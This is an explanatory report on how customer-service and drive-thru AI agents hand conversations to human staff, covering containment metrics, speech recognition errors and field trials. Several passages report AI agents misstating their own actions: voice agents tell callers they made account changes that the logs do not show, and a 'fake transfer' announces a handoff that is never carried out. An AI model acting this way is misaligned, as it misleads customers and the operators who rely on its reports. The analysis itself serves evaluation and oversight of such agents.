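# Designing handoff to human staff when customer-facing AI agents fail

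## What is a handoff, and when has the agent failed?

A customer-facing AI agent is software that talks or writes to a firm's customers, doing work that call-centre or counter staff would otherwise do. Firms use these agents to answer support calls, run support chats and take orders at drive-thru lanes. Some agents only answer questions, while others also change the firm's records, for instance by placing an order or issuing a refund. The firm that uses the agent is the deployer, and the company that supplies the agent, or the model behind it, is the vendor. A handoff happens when a live conversation passes from the agent to a member of staff. Industry documents usually call it an escalation or a transfer.

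Deployers need handoffs because agents do not handle every conversation correctly. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents on 3,300 simulated phone calls to a fictional bank. The agents handled 63.1% of the calls correctly overall, and the best agent handled 71%. Nearly all the calls connected, so most failures happened during the conversation. Six of the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may well do better.

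### One phone call and one chat

In one situation from that test, a caller has lost a bank card. The system receives the caller's voice as a stream of audio, and software first judges when the caller has finished speaking. A speech recogniser then turns the audio into text. A large language model reads the text along with the bank's written instructions and chooses whether to reply or call a tool, which is a function in the firm's own systems that the model can run. The test bank's agent has five tools, which look up a customer, find a card by its last four digits, change a card's status, order a replacement and update a delivery. The model receives the tool's result and writes a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. Engineers call this chain a cascade.

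For the lost card, the loop runs several times. The agent asks for the last four digits to find the account, then for the caller's name and an address or phone number. It may look at the record to check the answers but must not read any of it back until they match. Then it offers to freeze the card, orders the replacement and gives a delivery estimate of 14 business days. If the answers do not match, the agent must refuse and refer the caller to a published phone number, so the caller has to dial again.

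A mistake early in the chain carries through to the later steps. The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. A low rate can still hide a serious mistake. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) points out that one wrong character in a confirmation code barely changes the word error rate but makes the code unusable. Some agents have no separate recogniser and instead use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly. This can shorten delays and keep information in the voice that a transcript would lose, but it also removes the intermediate text that other software could have checked.

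A chat agent works in text, so it needs no speech recogniser or synthesiser. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a live chat agent that answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses. Suppose a customer asks why the bonus for inviting a friend has not arrived. The model can look up the customer's referral record, search the programme's rules, and find that the status updates within 96 hours after the friend has met all the conditions. It drafts an answer, checks the draft against what it has retrieved, and sends a revised version. A person can enter at any turn, because the agent must respond to each customer message in one of four ways: answer, ask a clarifying question, hand the chat to staff, or return the customer to general routing because the topic has changed.

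The bonus agent can read records but cannot change them. Many newer agents can, and Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) argue in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* that this changes the risk, since a mistake may now be a wrong refund or a cancelled booking as well as a wrong answer. They give the example of a customer who wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. An agent that loses the second half of that instruction could do something the customer didn't ask for.

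### How a handoff starts, and what it passes on

The simplest handoff starts with the customer, who types or says that they want a person.

A handoff can also start with the system. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a guide to its Copilot Studio product, separates two cases that look alike from outside. In one, the deployer has written a rule in advance, such as always sending a customer who wants to transfer more than $25,000 to a third party to staff, and nothing has gone wrong. In the other, the customer is stuck, for example because the agent has failed three times at the same task. Sometimes the language model itself has to decide whether to hand over. The test instructions in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a widely used test of service agents, tell a telecom agent to transfer the customer "if and only if" the request falls outside what it can do. The agent of Stoianov and colleagues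 hands over in a slightly wider set of cases, namely when a case needs authority that it lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when the customer keeps disputing its explanation. A hard question is no reason to hand over if the agent's sources contain the answer.

Other designs use the system's confidence to decide when to hand off. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, hand off to staff when confidence is low. This rule is only as good as the system's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a batch of answers 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them are correct.

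Finally, staff can step in without a request from the customer or an alert from software. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where a worker supervised each of the agent's chats through a monitoring screen. Software that detected problems sent 53% of 11,069 such chats to the worker, and the worker took over a further 12% before the software had flagged anything. Stepping in this way depends on the worker watching the chat, and these workers were handling other chats at the same time.

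Whichever way it starts, a handoff can happen with or without the conversation's history. Phone staff call these warm and cold transfers. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, define a warm transfer as one in which whoever is passing the customer on explains the case to the next person before leaving. In a cold transfer, the customer arrives with no explanation and has to start again. Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait.

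Dada and colleagues assumed that chatbots typically manage only cold transfers, but current products can do more. Copilot Studio can pass on the full conversation and any details the agent has collected. According to Microsoft, the staff member gets an alert, reads the history and continues the conversation. LiveKit's software for voice agents lets the agent either forward a phone call and drop out, or brief the staff member first and return to the caller if the transfer fails. These features don't show whether the briefing worked. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), which lists Copilot Studio and similar tools from Intercom and Salesforce as examples, notes that delivering the history does not establish that the person taking over has understood it.

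### Why containment misleads

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without any staff involvement, whether or not the agent solved the customer's problem. The intervention rate is the share in which staff step in. At a drive-thru, for example, staff might correct one item and leave the rest of the order to the agent.

Some definitions of containment are stricter in wording. Meyer and colleagues describe it as the share of calls that the system resolves without a person, and Gupta and colleagues define their "self-service rate" similarly. But software can rarely detect whether it has resolved a problem, and Stoianov and colleagues state that a closed chat is not necessarily a solved one. In Copilot Studio, for example, Microsoft counts a session as "resolved implied" when it times out and the agent is not waiting for any input from the customer. A customer who got what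 they needed and a customer who read a useless answer and closed the window can both be counted this way.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 conversations. It keeps 800 of them and gets 80 wrong. It hands the other 200 to staff, though it could have finished 60 of them correctly.

| | Agent kept it | Agent handed it over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could finish it correctly | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Conversation needed a person | 80 | 140 | 220 |
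| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Containment is 80% and the intervention rate is 20%. The 80 conversations that needed a person and did not get one are missed handoffs. The 60 that went to staff for no good reason are needless handoffs. Of the 220 conversations that needed a person, 140 (64%) reached one. The missed handoffs count as contained, so they raise the containment rate.

Containment can stay the same when the agent improves. If the agent hands over 200 conversations and all 200 needed a person, it keeps 800 as before, so containment is still 80%. But it gets only 20 of those 800 wrong, and 91% of the customers who needed a person reach one. If the deployer of the original agent instead hides the route to staff, so that 100 of the 140 customers who rightly got through now stay with the agent, containment rises to 90%, while the share of customers needing a person who reach one drops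 from 64% to 18%.

The table simplifies by treating every conversation the agent gets wrong as one that a person would have got right, but staff make mistakes too. Stoianov and colleagues put staff errors at no more than about 5% of the replies they checked by hand, but did not measure the rate across all their records.

Their own live test resembles the example. Over eight days the bonus agent closed 80.8% of 17,745 conversations without staff. Professional assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the conversations they reviewed, though in a separate review they judged only 0.7% to contain a critical one. The scripted bot it replaced had closed 63.3%, with errors in 25.9%. So containment and accuracy can rise together when the agent improves. Problems arise when a deployer pursues containment for its own sake. Gupta and colleagues report that a firm can typically raise customer satisfaction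 by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff, but this lowers its self-service rate. To count needless handoffs, someone has to review the conversations that staff took over and judge whether the agent could have handled them.

The recontact rate, the share of customers who come back about the same issue within a set period, is a partial check on containment. It depends heavily on the length of that period. Stoianov and colleagues counted returns within 48 hours and got 28.9%. Wang and colleagues allowed seven days and got 43%, but they studied a different business and mostly chats that human staff had handled, so the two figures are hard to compare. The rate also misses customers who believe a false answer, because they have no reason to come back until the mistake causes them a problem, which may be long after the period ends.

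### Failures that set off no alarm

Some failures produce a signal that software can act on, such as a tool returning an error, a request matching nothing the agent can do, or the model repeating itself. The bonus agent rejects a tool call with invalid details, and it also rejects a third identical call in a row when its searches are finding nothing. The model then gets one chance to correct itself, and a second rejection straight afterwards ends the run as a failure. Google Cloud gives deployers a running figure for the share of tool calls that fail. A deployer can set any of these events to trigger a handoff.

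A confident false answer produces no such event, because the caller hangs up satisfied. Meyer and colleagues compared what the voice agents told callers with what the agents had done in the bank's database, and found at least 27 clear mismatches across ten of the eleven agents. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log showed only the order. The mismatches are a small part of the 1,290 failed checks in the test, though Meyer and colleagues call their count conservative.

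The handoff itself can fail in the same way. The grading rules in *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, cover the "fake transfer", in which the agent says it is transferring the customer but never runs the transfer tool. The customer waits for staff who don't know they are waiting, and the conversation is recorded as contained because no staff took part.

An agent's failure can harm someone who is not on the call. When simulated callers failed the identity check and then probed for which detail was wrong, the agents passed only 13 of these 33 test calls. An agent could correctly refuse to touch the account and still give an impostor a useful hint.

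Customer ratings cannot fill the gap, because most customers never leave one. On Taobao, customers rated 17% of chats. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) found ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations on an online fundraising platform. One customer on that platform wrote politely about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then gave the lowest possible score. Automated tone analysis helps only a little. Among conversations that customers scored 3 or lower out of 5, a model's reading of tone caught 30%, and its direct estimate of satisfaction caught 31%. The study comes from a company whose own platform did the labelling, so there is little reason to think it understates how well the method works.

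A deployer therefore has to decide what should trigger a handoff even though many failures give no signal, how many missed and unnecessary handoffs to accept, and who pays when the agent tells a customer something false and no staff member steps in.

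## How far can speech recognition be trusted in noisy places?

Speech recognisers now make few mistakes on clear speech recorded close to the microphone. They make many more when the speaker is far away or other people are talking nearby, as at a drive-thru or on a busy street. How much these mistakes matter to a deployer depends on which words are wrong, but the standard measure, word error rate, weights all words equally.

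### Counting the errors in an order

For a transcript with S substitutions, D deletions (dropped words) and I insertions, where the speaker said N words, the word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a driver says "two cheeseburgers no pickles one large fries and a coke", which is ten words. One recogniser outputs "two cheeseburgers no pickles one large fry and coke". It has made one substitution and one deletion, so its word error rate is 20%, but the agent can still place the right order. Another recogniser outputs "two cheeseburgers pickles one large fries and a diet coke". Its rate is also 20%, from one deletion and one insertion, but both the burgers and the drink are wrong. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

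One remedy is to measure errors separately for the words where mistakes matter most. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports the usual error rate and a second one for sums of money only. A restaurant could do the same for items, quantities and words such as "no" and "extra".

### From clean recordings to a lane

In 2005 the best speech recognisers got 20–30% of words wrong. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best system now gets about 2% wrong on read speech and 5–12% wrong on spontaneous speech, which is closer to how people order food.

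Noise used to cause far more recognition errors. *Deep Speech* (2014) tested an early neural recogniser on 100 noisy recordings from ten speakers in places such as a cafeteria and a car in the rain. Deep Speech got 19% of words wrong, compared with 7% without noise, and Microsoft's Bing got 36% wrong, compared with 12% without noise. The speech was only slightly louder than the noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 to 6 decibels. Speech has about three times the power of the noise at 5 decibels, ten times at 10 and a hundred times at 20.

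Speech recognisers are now single models trained on years' worth of audio. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant for people with memory problems, reports word error rates of 7.2% at 20 decibels, 9.3% at 10 and 10.6% at 5. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2014, because the recordings differ and the 5-decibel figure covers only a quarter of the planned clips.

Speech is harder to recognise in a drive-through lane than in a clean recording with noise added. The customer talks through a car window, often a metre or more from the microphone, with the engine running and sometimes passengers talking. *AISHELL-5* (2025), a collection of speech recorded in cars, covers two to four speakers at once, open windows, wind, tyre noise, music and air conditioning.

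Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects separately in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. In October and November 2026 they streamed audio to eleven recognisers, some in more than one set-up. The noise test used 100 sentences from 100 speakers, which an earlier project had replayed in a room and recorded with a distant microphone.

| Recording | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
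|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Distant microphone, quiet room | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Distant microphone, television on | 10.3% | 50.4% |
| Distant microphone, several people talking | 38.7% | 94.9% |

When other people were talking, most of the errors were missing words. The recognisers rarely transcribed the background chatter, so an agent taking an order in these conditions would tend to receive too little of it. Performance in a quiet room did not predict performance in noise. Zoom's recogniser did worse than average in the quiet room but best in both noisy conditions. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds on 67 of the 100 recordings with other people talking.

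The figures come from one microphone in one room, and a restaurant can install better equipment, so they are not estimates for a real lane. Mansoor and colleagues also work for a company developing its own recogniser, though they have released their code and transcripts.

Other tests also suggest that competing voices do more harm than steady noise. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) describes a recogniser that follows whoever says its wake word. With an air conditioner running and nobody else speaking, its character error rate was under 3% at every fan setting except the highest, where it was 5.1%. With another person speaking, the rate was 6.1–10.6%. A drive-thru system would lack the wake-word cue, because customers do not say one. In a small pilot for *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants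 in noisy public spaces* (2026), one person spoke to a robot from about a metre away, and loud background noise raised the character error rate only from 6.7% to 7.2%.

Customers may also change language partway through an order. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in English and another language and checked whether the transcripts kept both. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted copy of Whisper (OpenAI's open recogniser) lost the other language in 86–99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to 33–46%. The speaker changed along with the language in these recordings, so results might differ when a single customer switches languages.

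### Voice agents on noisy calls

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested whole agents in *τ-Voice*, which turns the tasks of *τ²-Bench* into simulated phone calls. They tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Clean calls had a simulated caller with an American accent and no background noise. Realistic calls added other accents, indoor or street noise, a sudden sound about once a minute, gaps in the audio and interruptions. The agents completed 31–51% of tasks on clean calls and 26–38% on realistic ones, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text.

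Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the retail tasks. The average success rate was 55% on clean calls. Noise cut it by 4 points, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 7, and accents by 10. Accents lowered the success rate of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact sizes of the accent effects are uncertain.

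The agents' turn-taking errors could cause problems at a drive-through. OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people that needed no reply. If a driver asks a passenger "do you want fries?", an agent like this might add fries to the order. xAI's agent interrupted the caller nearly once per turn, and Google's failed to answer almost a third of the time.

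Better transcription would fix only some of these failures. Ray and colleagues reviewed 48 failed calls on tasks that most of the agents could do on clean calls but not on realistic ones. The agents' transcription errors caused 16 of the failures, and their reasoning errors caused another 16. Newer models may do better, but accents and noise also lowered the average score of the twelve systems Bogavelli and colleagues tested, by as much as 31 points out of 100 on some measures.

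### Speakers the average hides

An average error rate can look acceptable even when the recogniser fails some customers badly. If it gets 4% of words wrong for nine customers in ten and 30% wrong for the tenth, and they all say about the same amount, the overall rate is 6.6%.

Mansoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings of 107 people whispering the same passage, an extreme case of a quiet voice. One AssemblyAI recogniser had a word error rate of 8.1% overall, but 20% or more for 17 of the speakers. Dialect made a larger difference. The recognisers got between 3% and 14% of words wrong on Modern Standard Arabic from Egyptian speakers, and between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic at their default settings. Each set had only 20 clips, and Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the "errors" may be valid alternative spellings. According to TechSpot, staff at a Chinese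 power company's call centre complained that the AI's transcripts were full of mistakes caused by callers' accents, pronunciation and speed.

A customer whose accent the recogniser handles badly will probably have trouble on every visit. Deployers can find these problems by measuring error rates for each group of speakers, but they need test recordings from those groups.

### Words that nobody said

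Recognisers can also produce fluent text from audio that contains no speech. Word error rate cannot measure this on such clips, because it divides by the number of words spoken. Whisper is the best-studied case. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained unsupported content, and another study in which one version produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The rate evidently depends on the clips, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that every OpenAI version of Whisper it tested produced words for all 4,421 of its clips without speech.

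*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four recognisers other than Whisper produced text for 25–36% of files that contained only noise. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives examples from models that take in audio directly. When asked what the speaker had said in a recording of white noise, an audio version of GPT-4o produced a sentence about rising university tuition. However, OpenAI's hosted streaming version of Whisper produced no text for the ten speech-free clips that Mansoor and colleagues tried.

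Speech recognisers also invent text when transcribing real speech. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark invented passages in the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. On average, 31% of transcripts contained invented text, but the researchers chose difficult clips, so this figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. They found invented text even in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, and much of it consisted of short stock phrases. All seven recognisers had "okay" and "yeah" among their most common inventions, and six had "yes". An agent that has just asked a customer to confirm something could mistake these words for the customer's agreement.

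### How small errors add up

If a speech recogniser gets each item in an order wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 11.4% of six-item orders will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁶).

| Chance of getting an item wrong | Three items | Six items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 40.1% |

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a loud truck may cause errors on several items in one order and none in the next. The same number of mistakes then falls in fewer orders. With a 2% error rate per item, the share of six-item orders with a mistake could range from 2%, if errors always affected all six items together, to at most 12%.

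An error rate per item is different from an error rate per word. If an item takes four words and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong word is 7.8%. Many of those errors are harmless, like "fry" for "fries", so a deployer can't calculate its item error rate from a published word error rate and has to count wrong items in its own orders.

### Defences and what gets past them

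Many recognisers give a confidence score for each word or utterance, and the agent can ask again when the score is low. Word scores are little help in detecting words missing from the transcript, which were the main problem when other people were talking. Confidence scores are also weak protection against invented text, which is often fluent. The best detector Barański and colleagues tried caught 58.5% of transcripts with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

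Detecting silence is easier, but it can lead a system to discard real speech. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Whisper that produced text for 96.2% of clips without speech. Using Whisper's own estimate of whether anyone was speaking, they cut this to 4.3% while rejecting no more than 10% of the real speech. This may overstate how well the method works, because they had used the same clips during development. They also retrained part of the model to stay silent more often. On new clips, the share with invented text fell from 91.7% to 3.3%, but the model then returned nothing for 42.7% of speech in heavy noise and 38.7% of accented speech, compared with 8.0% of clean speech. A deployer that measured only invented text could mistake this for a success.

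A separate filter that removes silence before the audio reaches the recogniser can do similar damage. When Mansoor and colleagues put a common filter called Silero in front of Whisper, the word error rate on their whispered English recordings rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Another filter, TEN, raised it only to 10.7% but was more likely to treat background talk as speech.

A drive-thru has a limited menu, and some recognisers accept a list of words to expect, which should help with product names. Without such a list, Deepgram's recogniser got 81% of the words in names right in tests by Mansoor and colleagues, compared with 91% of other words. But names made up only 3–5% of the substituted words across the systems. Ordinary words made up about half, and a menu list is unlikely to help with "no" or "two". It also cannot settle which of two similar-sounding items the customer wanted, and it might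 turn a passenger's remark into a menu item.

In read-back, the agent repeats the order and the customer confirms or corrects it. If this corrects half the mistakes in the example above, the share of six-item orders with an error falls from 11.4% to 5.9%. Read-back fails when the customer is not listening or cannot hear over the engine. The same recogniser also processes the customer's reply, and it might mistake noise for "yeah". Asking the customer to repeat the details more carefully does not always work either. Ray and colleagues instructed their agents to ask callers to spell out names and email addresses, but the agents still got some wrong.

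The agent should also read back what the firm's system has recorded, since agents sometimes report changes they never made.

A confirmation screen avoids some of these problems if it takes its text directly from the order system. Customers can read it despite the noise and see that an item is missing. But a driver looking for a wallet may not check it, and a screen that lists "cheeseburger" without "no pickles" will hide the mistake. Phone callers usually have no screen, though a firm could text them a summary.

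Another defence is to check an action just before the agent carries it out. Chen and colleagues added a step that checks whether a proposed change affects the right record and respects the customer's conditions. This made the agent more reliable on retail requests with conflicting or changing instructions, but results across all the retail tasks were mixed. Such a check would probably not catch "diet coke" in place of "coke", because the order is still valid.

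### What recognition failures did in a call centre

The best field evidence on how these errors affect demand for staff comes from a telephone company that replaced its older automated phone system with a voice AI system. *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that studied Taobao) reports a natural field experiment on how the change affected call length, requests for staff and complaints.

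Complaints fell and stayed lower. Time spent with the machine and requests for staff rose at first, but only temporarily. For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced customers, while for complex requests the benefit depended on customers learning from earlier calls with the AI. The reduction in complaints was larger for older customers, women and people who had often used the old system.

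When the AI failed to recognise what callers said, more of them asked for staff and more complained. This finding is less certain than the overall effect on complaints, because recognition failures do not happen to callers at random. People with unusual requests or bad phone lines might have asked for staff anyway. The study also compared the AI with an older machine, so it does not show that callers preferred the AI to a person.

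It is less clear whether voice AI increases total requests for staff. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, a 2020 working paper, found no significant increase, while the 2023 article found a temporary one. Both versions found that recognition failures increased these requests. The system they studied predates today's language models, which can sometimes work out a garbled sentence from context but can also act on a wrong guess.

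## How often do drive-thru voice agents need staff?

Staff take over roughly one in six to one in four orders that a drive-thru agent starts. The range comes from three rounds of test visits to American fast-food restaurants in 2025 and 2026. Chains and vendors often publish lower figures, partly because they count interventions differently. One vendor's figure left out the remote workers who were entering the orders.

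### How a crew member takes over

In a lane without an agent, a crew member on a headset talks to each driver through the speaker and enters the order. This is the hardest job at a Taco Bell during the dinner rush, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026), because one worker has to handle a line of cars and repeat orders back over road noise. With an agent in the lane, a crew member can still listen on the headset and cut in. When that happens, the customer stays at the speaker and hears a new voice.

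*Emerging Experiences* (2025), by the mystery-shopping firm Intouch Insight, describes drive-thru orders in which staff stepped in. The firm pays people to pose as customers and record what happens. In one order, the agent added five salads, and when the shopper spoke up, a person confirmed that the shopper wanted only one of each item. In another, a shopper tried to change an item, and the agent repeatedly said the change wasn't available before a crew member came on.

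A crew member who has been listening to an order already knows what the customer wants when they cut in, so the handoff is warm without the briefing that someone picking up a transferred phone call would need. But listening also makes it tempting to cut in too soon. McDonald's chief executive Chris Kempczinski said in 2021 that it was a challenge to train workers not to jump in, NBC Chicago reported. Each needless handoff raises the intervention rate even though the agent has not failed.

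### The trials, chain by chain

McDonald's was one of the first large chains to try a voice agent. It bought the voice-ordering company Apprente in 2019, and by 2021 the software was taking orders at ten restaurants in Chicago. Chief executive Chris Kempczinski put its order accuracy at about 85% and said that staff had to take about a fifth of the orders. He also warned that expanding from ten restaurants to 14,000 would bring far more variation in menus, promotions, dialects and weather.

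IBM bought the technology later in 2021 and ran the next stage with McDonald's. The test had reached more than 100 restaurants when McDonald's ended it in June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Customers had posted videos of the agent's mistakes. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes one in which the agent kept adding chicken nuggets while the customers laughed and asked it to stop. In other posts, it added ketchup and butter to ice cream or picked up a nearby car's order. McDonald's declined to comment on the agent's accuracy, and IBM said the technology was fast and accurate in demanding conditions.

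Wendy's launched FreshAI, an agent it developed with Google Cloud, in 2023. By early 2025 the company had added the agent to more restaurants and planned to add it to others, and the agent could take orders in several languages. Mystery shoppers found some Wendy's lanes still using an agent in summer 2026.

Taco Bell has gone further than McDonald's. By July 2026 its agent, supplied by Omilia, was working at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, Revell (2026) reported in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. The chain had earlier had to rethink its plans after one man ordered 18,000 waters, according to *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, an opinion column in Restaurant Business. That order differs from the failures at McDonald's because an agent could hear "18,000 waters" correctly and still be wrong to accept it. A limit on quantities would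 catch such an order without better speech recognition.

Bojangles, a fried-chicken chain, uses a voice agent called Bo-Linda from the vendor Hi Auto. Besides taking orders, Bo-Linda passes on messages from the crew, such as waiting times and items that have run out. It was working at about 200 restaurants in early 2025. By October 2026 it was at nearly 500, with another 100 planned by mid-2027, according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026).

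Hi Auto also supplies Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands under one owner. Hi Auto (2026) announced in November that the contract would run through 2030 and that the agent would expand to more than 360 drive-thrus, which the chain expects to reach by the end of March 2027. The agent takes about 1.1 million orders a month and can follow a driver who switches from English to Spanish mid-order, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The share of orders that need the crew has halved since January.

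McDonald's returned to voice ordering in 2026 with Google, starting with a test at five restaurants. Its new agent, Archy, is part of a restaurant system called ArchIQ. Reid's *McDonald's Gives Google-Powered AI Drive-Thru a Second Chance* cites franchisee reports that Archy had handled more than a million transactions and completed 90% of orders without human help. In September McDonald's announced a US rollout starting in 2027. The company puts Archy's accuracy above 90% and expects the system to free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week, though PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) notes that nobody has audited these figures. Kempczinski's 2021 warning still applies, since results from a few restaurants may not carry over to the company's roughly 13,600 US locations.

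### Workers the customer cannot hear

An agent may also get help from people outside the restaurant. Presto Automation, a restaurant technology vendor, sold an agent called Presto Voice that depended on workers in the Philippines and India. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, described this in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

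Presto first deployed its own speech technology in September 2022. Software turned the driver's speech into text, a remote worker read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation into speech. The system could not process an order without the worker. In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that finished some orders without a worker, but remote workers still entered about 70% of orders until at least December 2023.

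In January 2023 Presto told investors that the agent had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. For units running on Presto's own technology, that rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. When interventions by everyone involved were included, those units had an intervention rate of 100%. Presto executives knew the terms could mislead, and one complained that month that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying its findings.

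Before Presto had its own technology, it sold Hi Auto's under the name Presto Voice. Presto's executives understood that people also assisted Hi Auto's system to some extent. That was in 2021 and 2022, and the system that Bojangles and Checkers use now may work quite differently. A deployer told of a high automation rate should still ask the vendor whether anyone outside the restaurant is helping.

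Using remote workers can be sensible if the vendor is open about it. The restaurant crew doesn't have to listen to the lane, and a Presto executive wrote in 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more with people involved. But remote workers cost money, and they can make it hard to tell what the agent can do alone. Presto removed them in a 2024 version called Pure AI, which refers an order to restaurant staff when it gets stuck. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* reported the reasoning of Gee Lefevre, then the interim chief executive, who argued that the remote workers had stepped in too often and kept the agent from learning from unusual orders. Presto warned restaurants that the new version would probably do worse at first. Lefevre later described its efficiency as "significantly higher" than before but gave no figures.

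A change like this can reduce the total amount of human help while increasing the crew's share of it. A restaurant that tracks only crew interventions would think the agent had gotten worse.

### What mystery shoppers counted

Intouch Insight has sent shoppers to drive-thru lanes with voice agents in three rounds of 120 visits each. In the January 2025 round, they visited Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's 40 times each, at lunch or dinner. Each shopper ordered a main item, a side and a drink, and asked for one customisation. The agent finished 89 orders without help. An employee stepped in to help or to complete the order in 26 visits (22%), and 42% of the shoppers in those visits blamed glitches in the agent.

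In that round, staff intervened in 3%, 30% and 33% of visits at the three chains, or 1, 12 and 13 visits out of 40. The text of the study does not specify which rate belongs to which chain. The rates are very uncertain because there were so few visits. If the visits were a random sample of each chain's orders, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 13% for the 3% rate, and from about 20% to 48% for the 33% rate. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the lowest rate and the other two. Either the agent or the crew's habits could be the reason.

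For Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), shoppers made 40 visits to each of three chains in June and July 2025. The voice agent took the whole order in 72% of visits. In 21%, it started the order before an employee took over, usually because the agent could not handle a customisation, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out. In the remaining 7%, it only greeted the customer.

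Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) covers 120 visits in June and July 2026 to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were reportedly using a voice agent. The agent took some or all of the order on 92 visits and finished 77 of those orders. On the other 28 visits it took none of the order. Perhaps the crew had switched it off, or the restaurant was not using it after all.

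Whether agents improved between 2025 and 2026 depends on what one does with those 28 visits.

| | January 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Agent finished the order | 89 | about 86 | 77 |
| Agent started, staff stepped in or finished | 26 | about 25 | 15 |
| Neither | 5 | about 9 | 28 |
| Finished, as a share of all visits | 74% | 72% | 64% |
| Finished, as a share of orders the agent started | 77% | 77% | 84% |

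In 2026 the agents did worse when measured against all visits, but better when measured against only the orders they started. The second measure is fairer to the software because it leaves out visits when the agent was switched off. The first is more useful to a restaurant owner planning a shift, because staff have to take the order whenever the agent doesn't, whatever the reason. If staff turn the agent off whenever the lane gets busy or the menu changes, for example, the 84% for started orders would cover only the easier hours.

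Neither change is large enough to be sure of. The 95% interval for 77 out of 92 is about 75% to 90%, and for 77 out of 120 it is about 55% to 72%. The shoppers also visited different chains in different rounds, with Bojangles in the January 2025 round and Burger King in the 2026 round.

### How accurate the orders were

Intouch Insight counts an order as accurate if the customer receives the right main item, side and drink, with any special requests. A kitchen mistake can therefore make an order inaccurate even if the agent took it correctly. Across the 13 chains in the main 2025 study, 87% of orders were accurate.

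In the summer 2025 visits, 81% of the orders that the agent took alone were accurate, compared with 95% of those that an employee took over. This is the best drive-thru evidence that handoffs help, and the true effect may be larger, since employees probably took over the harder orders. But employees took over in only about 25 visits, one of which ended in a wrong order. If handoffs made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

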